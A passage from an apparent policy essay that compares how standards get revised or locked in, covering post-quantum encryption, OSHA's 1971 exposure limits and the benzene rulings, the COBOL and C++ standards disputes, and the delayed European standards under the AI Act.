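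Hardware is harder to change. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the agency's warning that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. Each purchase of such equipment adds to the amount in use.

Outsiders cannot check the December evidence as they could the two PDF files of 2017, so they have to trust two AI companies and the agencies that examined the findings. Whitehouse, who learned of the discovery through classified channels, vouched that it was new and valid. Large technology companies accepted this within days, but promising to migrate is much easier than migrating. It is too early to know whether hospitals and small suppliers will respond to a danger that nobody will describe.

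Evidence can also arrive before adoption, when it is easiest to act on. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that researchers using its model Claude Mythos Preview had significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme. No production system was using HAWK, so nobody had to migrate. Anthropic's later work on lattices, the mathematical structures behind several post-quantum algorithms, gave another reason for caution because it suggests that one family of lattice methods is weaker than another. Bellovin judges this work irrelevant in practice without an impossibly large quantum computer, and NIST remains confident in its standards.

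Any replacement algorithm may therefore need to be replaced later. NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) defines crypto agility as the ability to change algorithms while systems keep running. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, describes this ability, rather than faith in any single algorithm, as the real measure of readiness after the December episode.

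### The exposure limits of 1971

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 created OSHA, the US workplace safety agency. For two years, the Act let OSHA adopt existing federal standards and consensus standards without the usual public hearings. The Senate committee behind the bill conceded that these standards might be less up to date than was desirable, but it wanted a national minimum in place immediately.

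In May 1971 OSHA used this power to adopt limits for more than 400 airborne chemicals. A permissible exposure limit is usually the highest average concentration a worker may breathe over an eight-hour shift. Most of the limits came from a 1968 list by the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), a private association. The government had already applied that list to its contractors, which made it a federal standard that OSHA could copy.

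ACGIH kept revising its list every year, but OSHA's copy stayed the same because the shortcut expired in 1973 and any later change needed a full rulemaking. Most of the 1971 limits are still in force. OSHA acknowledges that many are outdated, and its website lists stricter limits from ACGIH, California and the government's own research institute beside them. It advises employers to consider those, but it can enforce only its own. This meets every part of the test for lock-in, since better-supported limits exist, OSHA has the power to adopt them, and the old ones remain because changing them is difficult.

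In its early years OSHA could revise exposure limits quickly. In January 1974 the chemical company B.F. Goodrich reported that several workers at its plant in Louisville, Kentucky, had died of angiosarcoma, a very rare liver cancer. All had worked with vinyl chloride, the gas used to make PVC plastic. OSHA's limit for the gas was 500 parts per million. The agency lowered it to 50 with an emergency rule that April and to 1 with a permanent rule in October, about nine months after Goodrich's report. A federal appeals court upheld the permanent rule.

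### Two rulings that raised the burden of proof

Benzene, a chemical in petrol and many industrial processes, causes leukaemia. Leukaemia has other causes, so a doctor usually cannot tell whether benzene caused a particular case, and researchers have to compare death rates in groups of workers. In 1978 OSHA cut the workplace exposure limit from 10 parts per million to 1, under its policy of setting the lowest feasible limit for any substance that caused cancer unless someone could show that a higher level was safe.

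The oil industry sued, and in 1980 the Supreme Court struck down the new limit without a majority opinion. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four justices, held that OSHA must first show that the existing limit posed a significant risk and that the new one would reduce it. He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from drinking chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, but a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from breathing petrol vapour might well be. He added that the agency did not need anything like scientific certainty. OSHA has since used one death per thousand workers, over a working lifetime, as a guide to what counts as significant.

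OSHA then calculated the risk and issued a new benzene rule in 1987, with a limit of 1 part per million, the same limit it had chosen nine years earlier. It estimated that 45 years of exposure at the old limit would cause 95 leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, compared with 10 at the new one. William Nicholson and Philip Landrigan, specialists in occupational medicine, estimated in 1989 that exposures above the new limit during the delay would eventually cause between 30 and 490 deaths. The range is wide because this kind of harm is hard to count, even afterwards.

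The ruling has a reasonable defence. A rule on benzene costs employers money, and a requirement to estimate the risk stops an agency from imposing that cost to prevent trivial dangers. The 1987 rule also had a far better scientific basis than the 1978 one. But the court required an estimate for each substance, and OSHA had more than 400.

In 1989 OSHA tried to clear the backlog with a single rule that tightened 212 limits and added 164 new ones, many of them from ACGIH's updated list. It estimated that the rule would prevent nearly 700 deaths a year. Industry groups sued because they thought some limits were too strict, and unions sued because they thought some were too weak. In 1992 the federal appeals court in Atlanta ruled that OSHA could cover many substances in one rule, but had to show for each that the existing risk was significant and that the affected industries could meet the new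 limit. Because OSHA had relied on general reasoning, the court struck down the whole rule, including limits that nobody had specifically challenged. OSHA went back to enforcing the 1971 limits in 1993, so the unions' suit had helped leave workers with less protection than the 1989 rule would have given them.

### How long a new OSHA rule takes

In an April 2012 report (GAO-12-330), GAO found that OSHA took an average of seven years and nine months to issue the 58 significant health and safety standards it completed between 1981 and 2010. The times ranged from 15 months to 19 years. Experts and officials told GAO that the main causes of the long timelines were a growing number of procedural requirements, changes in the agency's priorities and the demanding standard that courts apply when they review its rules. GAO also found that OSHA had issued no emergency standard for nearly 30 years,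 partly because employers had so often defeated them in court.

The average probably understates the delay because it covers only rules that OSHA finished. It leaves out, for example, the rule on silica, a mineral dust that scars the lungs and causes cancer. The government's research institute recommended a limit of 50 micrograms per cubic metre in 1974. OSHA put a new rule on its agenda in 1997, was still working on it when GAO reported, and issued it in 2016 with the same limit.

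At the average pace GAO found, OSHA would take about 3,100 years to update 400 limits one at a time, and more than 300 years if it could work on ten at once.

### Proof or procedure?

Two explanations fit the contrast between SHA-1 and benzene. People may act faster on a break they can see and repeat than on a difference in death rates. Or a technical agency that can rewrite its own standards may act faster than one that has to win in court. The cases in between suggest that both matter.

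OSHA, which also regulates benzene, revised its limit for vinyl chloride within a year. The cancer vinyl chloride caused was so rare that a few cases at one plant pointed to the chemical almost as clearly as two files with the same fingerprint point to a broken hash function. The comparison with benzene is imperfect because OSHA acted on vinyl chloride before the Supreme Court raised the burden of proof. A similar discovery today would probably take longer to lead to a permanent rule.

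Although the harm from benzene is statistical, ACGIH, which has a light procedure for revising its limits, lowered its benzene limit to half a part per million in 1997, while OSHA's has remained at 1. But ACGIH's limits bind nobody unless a government adopts them, so employers had less reason to fight the change. The speed of revision therefore depends partly on how much a standard demands. This also qualifies the encryption cases, since NIST's standards bind federal agencies and not the web. Browser makers were the ones who forced websites to abandon SHA-1.

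Costs differ as well. One software update can replace an algorithm in the browsers of millions of people, whereas cutting benzene exposure means installing new ventilation in each factory. Changes to encryption are also slow when they require replacing equipment, as NIST's estimate of 10 to 20 years suggests.

Someone also has to produce a visible break of an encryption standard. RSA Data Security paid for a demonstration because it sold a rival product, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation paid for one to win a political argument. Neither demonstration hurt anyone, because the decrypted messages were only tests. Nobody can ethically expose workers to benzene to settle an argument, so evidence about a chemical limit comes only after people fall ill, and it accumulates slowly.

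Flaws in AI safety standards could resemble those in encryption or those in workplace exposure limits. Suppose a developer's model passes a test for dangerous hacking skills, and researchers then show that it succeeds when they give it better tools. Others can repeat the experiment on isolated computers, and a body that controls its own test can correct the test. A claim that a risk threshold is too high is closer to the benzene dispute, and may be harder to prove, because for the gravest risks there may be no victims to count. If a law required a regulator to show a significant risk before tightening such a threshold, as the courts require of OSHA, the regulator would need a risk estimate that nobody yet knows how to calculate.

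## Who delays revision? The fights over COBOL and C++

OSHA's exposure limits went out of date partly because anyone who disliked a new one could challenge it in court. Programming-language standards are voluntary and seldom end up in court, but objectors have also delayed their revisions for years. Simcoe's work on internet standards showed that commercial stakes slow committees down, and the disputes over COBOL and C++ show who has those stakes.

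Four groups take part in disputes over revising a language standard. Users have written programs in the language and want them to keep working. Vendors sell compilers and computers to those users. Implementers build compilers and libraries for a vendor or a free software project. Committee members draft the standard and vote on it, and most work for a company in one of the other groups.

### The COBOL draft of 1981

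ANSI's COBOL committee began revising the 1974 standard in June 1978 and had a full draft by September 1981. Much of the draft was new and harmless to old programs, such as the EVALUATE statement, which let a program choose among many cases without a complicated series of jumps. But the draft also changed or deleted features that existing programs used.

*Cost-Benefit Impact Study on the Adoption of the Draft Proposed Revised X3.23* (Fiorello and Cugini, 1983), a report for the National Bureau of Standards, listed 55 incompatible changes in the draft COBOL standard, five of which the committee had already withdrawn. Some were deletions, such as ENTER, which let a programmer switch to another language within a program. Others came from adding about 50 reserved words, including CLASS, ORDER and TEST, which programmers could no longer use as names. A school whose program had a data item called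 CLASS would have to rename it before the program would compile under the new standard.

About a third of the changes defined something that the 1974 text had left open, such as the order in which a program works out certain values, and that each manufacturer had decided for itself. A single definition would make it easier to move programs between machines, but a program that relied on a different choice might give different results.

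The most notorious deletion was ALTER, a statement that changes where a jump elsewhere in the program leads:

```
PAY-STEP.
    GO TO NORMAL-PAY.

*   Perhaps hundreds of lines later:
    ALTER PAY-STEP TO PROCEED TO HOLIDAY-PAY.
```

After the last line runs, the jump in PAY-STEP goes to HOLIDAY-PAY, although the text still shows NORMAL-PAY. A reader cannot tell where PAY-STEP leads without searching the whole program for ALTER statements.

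### The threat to sue

Opposition to the COBOL revision started before the draft was complete. In January 1981 Joseph Brophy, a senior vice-president of Travelers Insurance, threatened to sue the committee because the draft was incompatible with the 1974 edition. Travelers had about 40 million lines of COBOL. The 1974 edition had itself made 44 incompatible changes. Brophy called the company's earlier conversions "non-productive".

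Later that year the Data Processing Management Association, which represented computing managers, opposed the draft, calling the conversion costs "prohibitive". The first public review drew about 2,200 responses, of which 1,700 were negative form letters and fewer than a dozen were favourable. The form letters mainly show how well the opponents had organised, but some other respondents analysed the effects in detail and predicted conversion costs of at least 50 cents a line. At that rate, Travelers would have paid $20 million.

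A decade later, Meissner (1992) wrote in *Why is Cobol ignored in compiler textbooks?*, a post to an online discussion group, that the committee's attempt to remove ALTER had led to five years of threatened lawsuits. He said he had not been there, but had heard that the trouble began with an insurance company that had lost the source code of programs that used ALTER. The company was reportedly afraid that an IBM emulator, which let newer machines run those old programs, would stop working.

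Other sources support part of Meissner's account. Trade newspapers reported Brophy's threat at the time, and Fiorello and Cugini's list confirms that the committee proposed deleting ALTER and then withdrew the proposal. Lost source code is a less believable cause. A company without source code cannot recompile its programs, so a new COBOL standard would not affect them. The committee also had no control over IBM's emulator. Brophy publicly complained about the cost of converting source code, which a company can only do if it still has the code. Meissner or his informants may have merged two stories.

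### What conversion would cost

The National Bureau of Standards had to advise the federal government on whether to adopt the new edition of the COBOL standard. Fiorello and Cugini interviewed officials and scanned 1,068 programs from 11 agencies, about 1.3 million lines. Roughly 80% of the programs contained something that an incompatible change might affect.

That figure exaggerates the problem. The draft specified that output following a DISPLAY statement starts on a new line. Most compilers already worked this way, but the scan counted every DISPLAY as a possible conflict. With DISPLAY excluded, the share fell to about 40%.

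Fiorello and Cugini estimated the cost at $17.9 million over ten years. They started from the 250,000 to 300,000 COBOL programs that federal agencies owned, about 15% of which went out of use each year. If the changeover took two years, about 72% of the old code (0.85 × 0.85) would still need converting. They graded each change by how much work it required, from automatic translation to rewriting part of a program's logic.

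This comes to about 5 cents for each line of COBOL the government owned, a tenth of what the objectors had predicted. The figure is lower largely because Fiorello and Cugini expected almost nobody to convert a program just to match the standard. Federal policy did not require it, and agencies kept their old compilers for years after a new edition. Programmers already reopened a typical program two or three times a year for maintenance and could make the changes then.

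Fiorello and Cugini estimated the benefits by assuming that the new features would save programmers 5% of the time they spent writing code for new programs and 1% of the time they spent maintaining old ones, and that use of the features would spread by ten percentage points a year. For a federal workforce of 118,000 programmers, about half of them working on COBOL, the estimated savings came to $90.2 million over ten years.

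The savings rates were informed guesses, because the interviews and the scan showed that agencies could use the new features but not how much time they would save. Still, the benefits would have covered the costs even if they had been 80% smaller. By the same estimates, agencies that started a year later would have lost about $16 million in benefits over the ten-year period, nearly as much as the whole conversion would cost.

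Fiorello and Cugini called the costs "concentrated and visible", and the benefits more speculative and more evenly spread. Divided among some 59,000 COBOL programmers, the benefits were worth about $150 a year to each, or a little over one working day, which was too little to prompt a letter to the standards committee. Many programmers who would have gained had not yet started their careers, since most of the benefit lay in programs that nobody had written yet. A manager with millions of lines of old code, on the other hand, could estimate the cost of conversion and send the figure to the committee. The five-to-one ratio in favour of the draft therefore had almost no effect on the letters the committee received.

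The objectors still had a reasonable case. Fiorello and Cugini acknowledged that savings of this kind often disappear into slack time, so a company could pay for a conversion and never be able to show what it had gained. They studied federal agencies, and an insurer's programs may have been harder to change. Their sponsor, whose job was to promote common standards, also had an interest in the outcome. But almost all the federal managers they interviewed, who had been through conversions, said changing source code was one of the easier parts. Moving data and the instructions for running jobs had caused them far more trouble.

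### Pressure from abroad and a compromise

Other countries were also waiting for a new edition. ISO had set up an international group of COBOL experts in 1979 and made it a formal working group in 1982. By early 1984 foreign pressure was front-page news in the American trade press, as in Computerworld's *International Group Forcing U.S. Hand on Cobol Standard* (1984). Manufacturers sold computers worldwide, so American objectors would have gained little from blocking a text at home that everyone else adopted.

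The committee also made concessions. Besides restoring ALTER, it kept ENTER and several other features that the draft had deleted, but put them in a new category of "obsolete" elements. Compilers had to keep accepting these until the next full revision, which would drop them. The Data Processing Management Association withdrew its opposition in 1983, praising the committee's response to the public's concerns. A second public review still produced about 1,000 responses, most of them negative, but the final review produced only 25.

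In 1984 the computer maker DEC released a compiler based on the draft and reported that converting programs from the 1974 edition caused few problems. ISO's working group accepted the American text with several changes in 1985, and ANSI and the other national bodies adopted it. The next full revision appeared in 2002, so ALTER remained in the standard for 21 years after the committee's draft left it out.

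The objectors delayed the whole edition by about four years, including new features that threatened nobody. They probably also made the final text easier to accept, because marking features as obsolete gave users the notice that the 1981 draft had not given them. Fiorello and Cugini had advised against making the draft any more compatible. They calculated that keeping ENTER would cut conversion costs by $6.6 million, but that this saving would disappear if the hard-to-maintain code it encouraged reduced benefits by 7%.

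### Trigraphs

C needs punctuation that some computers of the 1980s could not produce. Many countries used national versions of the standard character set in which local letters replaced less common symbols, so a German terminal could show `ä` where a C programmer had typed `{`. IBM's mainframes used a different encoding, EBCDIC, in which the code for `#` or `[` depended on the country. The C committee therefore included nine trigraphs in the 1989 standard, three-character codes made only of characters that every system shared, and C++ inherited them.

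| Trigraph | Stands for | Other spelling in C++ |
|---|---|---|
| `??=` | `#` | `%:` |
| `??(` and `??)` | `[` and `]` | `<:` and `:>` |
| `??<` and `??>` | `{` and `}` | `<%` and `%>` |
| `??!` | vertical bar | `bitor` |
| `??'` | `^` | `xor` |
| `??-` | `~` | `compl` |
| `??/` | backslash | none |

The other spellings do not work inside quoted text, where trigraphs do. This made trigraphs useful on a mainframe and a nuisance elsewhere, because the compiler replaced them before it did anything else, including in places where the programmer only wanted question marks:

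```cpp
puts("What??!");      // prints: What|

// Does this work??/
total = total + 1;    // never runs
```

In the second example, the compiler turns `??/` into a backslash, which at the end of a line joins that line to the next. The comment therefore includes the next line, and the program skips the addition.

During the drafting of C++11, Britain's national body asked the committee to deprecate trigraphs, calling them a complicated solution to an old problem and confusing to non-experts. A search of public code had found no sign that anyone used them. The core language working group agreed to the request at a meeting in Summit, New Jersey, in early 2009, and IBM's representatives promised to find out whether the search had missed anything.

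In June 2009 Wong and colleagues at IBM reported that customers' problem reports showed large companies using trigraphs heavily, in private code that search engines could not index. One customer, whose software ran on Windows, Unix and IBM mainframes around the world, wrote that it could not rely on square brackets working everywhere. IBM's own header files (shared code that other programs include) started with `??=`, the trigraph for `#`, because a file has to declare which national version of EBCDIC it uses. That declaration starts with `#`, which the compiler may not recognise until it has read the declaration.

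IBM also feared that once the committee had deprecated the codes, marking them for possible removal, it could give them a new meaning. Old programs would then compile but do something different. Wong and colleagues also argued that C was unlikely ever to drop trigraphs, but C dropped them in its 2024 edition.

At the next meeting, in Frankfurt, IBM asked for a solution that would not break its customers' code. *Core issue 789* (Vandevoorde, 2009) proposed one that September. Vandevoorde works for the Edison Design Group, which built the only full version of `export`. The proposal would have removed trigraphs as a general mechanism but kept their most common uses as ordinary symbols, and it would have left question marks in comments unchanged. The committee did not adopt it, and C++11 kept trigraphs without deprecating them.

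### The vote of 2014

The question returned in June 2014 at Rapperswil in Switzerland, where the working group that handles changes to the language voted on removal. Wong, Tong and colleagues (2014), in *IBM comment on preparing for a Trigraph-adverse future in C++17*, recorded the counts:

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Remove trigraphs? | 9 strongly for, 6 weakly for, 6 neutral, 3 weakly against, 2 strongly against |
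| The same, with no neutral option | 10 strongly for, 9 weakly for, 3 weakly against, 3 strongly against |
| Which of three options? | 16 for removal, 5 for deprecation, 6 for no change |

IBM and Canada were among those strongly against. The two overlapped considerably, since Wong and his co-authors worked for IBM in Canada. IBM complained that the committee was repeating its 2009 argument with no new information. Most of those present wanted to skip the deprecation stage that IBM had blocked five years earlier.

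Bjarne Stroustrup, who created C++, asked IBM to find out how many people still used trigraphs. Wong and colleagues replied that October but gave no number. Confidentiality agreements prevented them from naming customers, but they described major North American banks that cleared cheques with mainframe software. The banks had debugged these programs over so many years that they would never move them to another platform. IBM admitted that removing trigraphs from C++ would therefore leave the banks' code largely unaffected, because it would stay on IBM's own compilers, which would probably keep trigraphs.

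Mixed code was a greater worry because a program might combine old headers that needed trigraphs with newer code that used `??` as ordinary text, and no single compiler setting would work for both.

IBM conceded that removing trigraphs would make C++ easier to teach for most people, and said it would not oppose the whole of C++17 over the issue. It would still vote against removal, because "someone must speak for the minority of users who cannot speak for themselves". C++17 appeared without trigraphs. Of the leading free compilers, GCC already ignored trigraphs unless a programmer asked for them or requested strict conformity with the standard, and Clang had made them optional soon after the vote in Rapperswil.

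IBM's objection in 2009 probably delayed the removal of trigraphs from C++ less than it seems from the dates. Britain had asked only for deprecation, and C++14 was a small revision, so C++17 might have been the first edition to drop them anyway. C took longer to remove them. In March 2022, *Removing trigraphs??!* (Seacord, 2022) proposed that the C committee do so because it had just added `@` and `$` to the language's basic characters, and neither had a trigraph. The committee could either add two trigraphs or remove all nine.

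Seacord searched a large index of public code for `??=`. He found 22 deliberate uses, all in compiler tests, and three accidental ones. None was in production code. He searched for only one of the nine codes, although IBM's headers began with that one. The search also missed private code, such as a bank's, a weakness IBM had pointed out 13 years earlier.

Seacord's other argument applied however many people still used trigraphs. A compiler has always been free to decide how it converts the characters in a file before it starts work, so a supplier whose customers need trigraphs can translate them at that point and still conform to the standard. IBM had made the same observation in 2014, when it called the removal "relatively benign". Once both sides recognised this, they mostly disagreed about who should do the work of supporting trigraphs, and IBM could do it with little effort.

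### Programs that nobody can recompile

The C++ committee's largest argument over compatibility concerned programs that companies had already compiled. A large program usually consists of pieces that different people compiled at different times, and these pieces have to agree on how data is arranged in memory. Suppose a library changes a small data structure:

```cpp
struct Point { int x; int y; };          // old: y starts 4 bytes in
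struct Point { int x; int z; int y; };   // new: y starts 8 bytes in
```

A program compiled with the old version tries to read `y` four bytes in, where `z` is now stored. It may crash or, worse, continue with the wrong number. Recompiling everything solves the problem but requires the source code of every piece. Programmers call such arrangements the application binary interface, or ABI.

The C++ standard does not specify an ABI, but some changes to its standard library force implementers to break theirs. C++11 ruled out the way GCC's library stored text. GCC's maintainers switched to a new layout in 2015 and shipped the old one beside it, but users had to sort out the errors that arose when they combined code that used different layouts. Some Linux distributions kept the old layout for years, and few implementers wanted to go through another such change.

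Microsoft used to break binary compatibility with each major release of its compiler, and its customers rebuilt their programs. From 2015 it kept successive releases compatible, and customers began to rely on that.

At a meeting in Prague in February 2020, Titus Winters asked the committee either to plan an ABI break or to tell users openly that there would never be one. Winters was a Google engineer who chaired the group in charge of the library's development. He pointed out that members routinely abandoned proposals when implementers warned that they would break the ABI, although the committee had never formally adopted a rule against breaking it.

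Google had a strong interest in breaking C++'s binary compatibility. It compiles nearly all its software from source, so it could rebuild everything, and at its scale a small gain in speed saves many machines. The standard library's tool for searching text, for example, is known to be slow, and implementers cannot fix it properly without changing its layout. Companies that used compiled libraries from suppliers who had closed or lost the source had reason to oppose a break, as did Linux distributions that would have had to rebuild thousands of packages together.

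In informal polls, the members in Prague did not support an ABI break in C++23. They favoured one in a later, unspecified edition and declined to promise permanent stability. They also preferred performance to ABI stability where the two conflicted. Each answer was defensible, but together they left the existing practice in place because nobody set a date for a break. C++23 came out without a general break.

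This practice gives everyone who learns the language more to learn. When the committee wanted a tool called `lock_guard` to handle several locks at once, changing it would have broken the ABI, so C++17 added a second tool, `scoped_lock`, and kept the first. Some of the people who lost the argument began working on alternatives. In 2022 Google engineers presented Carbon, an experimental successor to C++, partly because of the committee's reluctance to break binary compatibility.

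### Whose interests prevailed

| Group | COBOL, 1981–85 | Trigraphs, 2009–17 | Binary compatibility, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Owners of old code organised against the draft, and most people who would gain were silent | Some mainframe customers objected through IBM | Google wanted a break, and firms that depended on old compiled libraries did not |
| Vendors | DEC sold a compiler with the new features before the text was final | IBM objected, but could keep the feature for its customers | Microsoft had made compatibility part of what it offered |
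| Implementers | Most federal installations already ran two compilers | GCC and Clang made trigraphs optional | Library maintainers would have had to manage the break |
| Committee members | Proposed the changes, faced a threatened lawsuit and gave ground | Voted for removal by a wide margin | Postponed the decision |

Users with old code were behind the resistance in every case, but the outcomes had different causes. COBOL's users were numerous and organised, and they wrote to the committee themselves. The mainframe customers had a vendor with seats on the committee, and they lost once the vendor found it could support them without the standard. Concentrated costs explain the outcome in Prague less well, because Google, also a large and well-represented user, expected to gain from a break. But a break would have worked only if many independent companies had rebuilt their software together.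 Implementers also had an informal veto, since a change to the library has no effect if nobody ships it.

Committee members had their own reasons to delay a decision. Most are volunteers or on loan from an employer, and they are blamed by name when a change they make breaks other people's programs, a risk that Brophy's threat made unusually clear. They rarely hear from the people inconvenienced by an old feature they left alone.

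Vendors are the hardest group to judge, because a company that speaks for its customers also represents its own interests. IBM said in 2014 that removing trigraphs would not specifically harm it, and its willingness to let C++17 pass suggests it was sincere. But the other members had to rely on IBM's account of who the customers were and what they needed. Companies on AI standards committees will also describe costs that other members can't verify, which is one reason to ask who sits on the European committees.

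The objectors were right that public evidence misses some users. Banks do not publish their software, and Wong and colleagues expected that neither side would ever know the exact number of trigraph users. A committee that ignores users it cannot find will break important software, but if it accepts every claim about hidden users, any supplier can keep any feature indefinitely by citing a customer it is not allowed to name.

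Fiorello and Cugini found a way around this in 1983. Eleven agencies gave them programs that outsiders could not otherwise have read, and they counted the conflicts and published each agency's total without publishing the code. The next public review was still mostly negative, but the committee now had a figure that came from neither side. Neither the search for trigraphs nor the polls in Prague had an equivalent. For AI standards, a government institute that can test models and read developers' records in confidence could provide an independent figure when a company says that a stricter test would be too expensive.

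## Europe's AI standards and the stand-ins used while they are late

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, before anyone had written the standards that companies would need in order to follow its most demanding rules. Most of those standards are still missing. EU institutions have meanwhile postponed the rules, promised guidance and promoted a voluntary code. Like COBOL, these are stand-ins, and companies may build on them before the replacements are ready.

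### How the Act depends on standards

The most detailed rules cover high-risk AI systems, which could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or helps decide on loans, and AI components in surgical robots. Developers of these systems have to manage risks, use suitable data, keep records, allow for human oversight, and make the systems accurate and secure.

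The Act describes these duties in general terms. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. A company that sells software for sorting job applications needs to know which errors to count, on which test data, and how many are too many. Since 1985, EU lawmakers have usually left such details of product law to the European standards bodies.

The Commission first sends a request to the standards bodies, which may refuse it. For AI it asked CEN and CENELEC, whose joint committee, JTC 21, writes the drafts. Each draft then goes to a public enquiry, in which anyone can comment through a national standards body, and normally to a formal vote of the national bodies. The Commission checks the result against the law and, if it is satisfied, cites the standard in the Official Journal. Companies that follow the standard get a presumption of conformity only after this citation.

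The Commission can refuse a standard but cannot rewrite it. In January 2025 the European Commission (2025) told Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates corporate lobbying, that it was not responsible for the content the standards bodies produced. In a fuller reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, it later accepted a duty to monitor the work in detail. If a standard proves inadequate after citation, a member state or the European Parliament can object, and the Commission can keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. A better text would still have to come from the committee, unless the Commission wrote its own rules.

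### Two missed deadlines

The Commission sent its first request in May 2023, more than a year before the Act entered into force, with a deadline of April 2025. This left 23 months to write a whole set of standards on a new subject, whereas ISO and IEC allow three years for a single standard. In September 2024 CEN and CENELEC reported significant delays. The request had also gone out of date, because lawmakers had changed the Act after the Commission wrote the request.

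In June 2025 the European Commission replaced the request with its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which kept the same ten subjects, from risk management to conformity assessment, and matched the requirements to the final Act. It set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks later, which the committee also missed.

JTC 21 might have saved time on quality management, one of the ten subjects, by adopting ISO/IEC 42001, the existing international standard for AI management systems. The Commission found it unsuitable because its concept of risk and its overall objective differed fundamentally from the Act's. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. An organisation that starts from its own objectives may treat harm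 to job applicants as one business concern among many.

The Commission therefore declined to use ISO/IEC 42001 as a stopgap, although it was convenient and already had users. If the Commission had cited it, every certified company would have had a reason to oppose a later replacement. Because the Commission refused, the committee had to write its own standard while the deadlines passed.

The drafts also had faults. About a dozen officials reviewed all of them in February 2025, two months before the first deadline. The main problems were with how detailed the technical requirements were, what each standard covered and how the standards fitted together.

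CEN and CENELEC then shortened the procedure. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Leon Smith and colleagues, 2026), six of the most delayed drafts can go straight to publication after a positive enquiry vote, without the formal vote that normally follows. The two bodies aimed to finish by the end of 2026. The Commission also agreed to assess drafts before the enquiry, when the committee can still correct them easily.

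Skipping the formal vote makes stopgaps more likely. The vote gives national bodies a second look at a text after the committee has dealt with the comments. Without it, the committee has a stronger reason to leave a difficult objection for the next edition, since a major change could use up the time saved.

According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, one standard had appeared by 21 October 2026. It covers quality management for organisations that provide AI systems, and it came 41 months after the first request. The rest were still in development, including the drafts on risk management, dataset quality, bias and cybersecurity.

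### A postponement that enlarges the installed base

Lawmakers responded to the delay with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It is dated 8 July 2026, was published in the Official Journal on 24 July, and took effect on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun to apply.

| High-risk systems | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
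| Uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The regulation's preamble attributes the delay to the late standards and to the slow creation of national authorities and of arrangements for checking products. Lawmakers concluded that companies would otherwise face much higher costs than expected. In its November 2025 proposal, the Commission wanted the duties to start once it confirmed that standards or other support were ready, and no later than the dates in the table. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, chose fixed dates, so the duties will start in December 2027 whether or not the standards exist, unless lawmakers intervene again.

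The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the postponement only gives the EU more time. People who want stricter rules could also object that time alone does not produce better ones. But the postponement does give JTC 21 a chance to finish its standards before companies depend on them. If the duties had started on time, companies would have built their own methods without a standard and might later have resisted one that differed from those methods.

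But each postponement also lets more products escape the rules and come into use without having to follow the standards. The AI Act exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the duties start, until their design changes significantly. The 2026 regulation clarifies that this covers later copies of the same type and model. A company that first sells an exam-scoring system in November 2027 can go on selling it unchanged without meeting the new requirements, while a competitor that launches an identical system a month later has to meet them all.

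The exemption may matter less for AI than for lifts or boilers, because developers often replace the model inside a product, and a significant design change ends the exemption. This rule also gives the owner of an exempt system a reason to avoid significant changes, including safety improvements.

The Commission can fill the gap in other ways. Under Article 41 of the Act, it can write common specifications, which are detailed rules that also give a presumption of conformity. It told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory. In the meantime, it might issue guidance, which would indicate what regulators expect but would not give companies the same legal protection.

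The Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC expires on 28 February 2027. If drafts are still unfinished then, the Commission will have to extend or replace the request, as it did in 2025. The expiry forces the Commission to look at the project again, but it does not remove any standard the committee has already published.

### How an early text constrains later ones

The quality-management standard came out before the others because it was ready sooner. The Act requires a provider's quality-management system to include procedures for handling data, monitoring products after sale and managing risk. A company that adopts the new standard will therefore arrange its staff and records around procedures that other standards have yet to define.

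If the risk-management group decides that developers should reassess a system's risks at a stage the published standard does not provide for, the committee could reopen that standard, repeat the enquiry and ask the Commission for another assessment. Or it could change the risk-management draft, which nobody outside the committee uses yet. Changing the draft takes much less work, so the standard that happened to be ready first will tend to shape the others, even when they cover more important subjects.

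JTC 21 has a Technical Coherence Forum to deal with such conflicts, and the Commission's early reviews should catch some of them, but both work best before publication.

The 2026 regulation extends the dependence beyond JTC 21. Its preamble calls for the Commission to request further standards for companies that must comply with both the AI Act and another product law, such as the one on medical devices, and for the European standards bodies to base these on the AI standards already cited in the Official Journal. Machinery makers may also rely on the AI Act's standards until committees write equivalents for machinery. Lawmakers want to spare companies from testing and documenting the same thing twice, which is a real benefit. But reusing the standards also means that correcting a poor definition in an early one could require several committees to revise their own texts.

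The cybersecurity draft may already be falling behind. AI agents, systems that plan and carry out a series of actions using other software, create new openings for attackers. Security researchers have classified many of these attacks, but Nannini and colleagues report that this research came after the drafting cycle and was not reflected in the working documents of January 2026. They also cite The Future Society, a policy organisation, which concluded in a report that the standards would "likely fail to fully address risks from agents". The committee had recognised that agents need particular attention, and it can still change the draft before publication, but adding the material afterwards would require a revision.

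Outsiders could count the public responses to the COBOL draft, but they cannot tell how contested these drafts are. The risk-management draft had not reached public enquiry by early 2026, and CEN and CENELEC do not let working documents leave the bodies involved. Only participants can therefore see how many comments experts have made on the draft and how many the committee has set aside. If members accept a weak passage to meet the deadline, outsiders will not know that they regarded it as temporary.

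### A code in place of a standard

The Act treats general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, separately from high-risk systems. Providers of general-purpose models have had legal duties since August 2025, and they have additional duties for models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act identifies mainly by the amount of computation used in training. By October 2026 the Commission had not asked anyone to write harmonised standards for these duties. It points companies to the Code of Practice instead.

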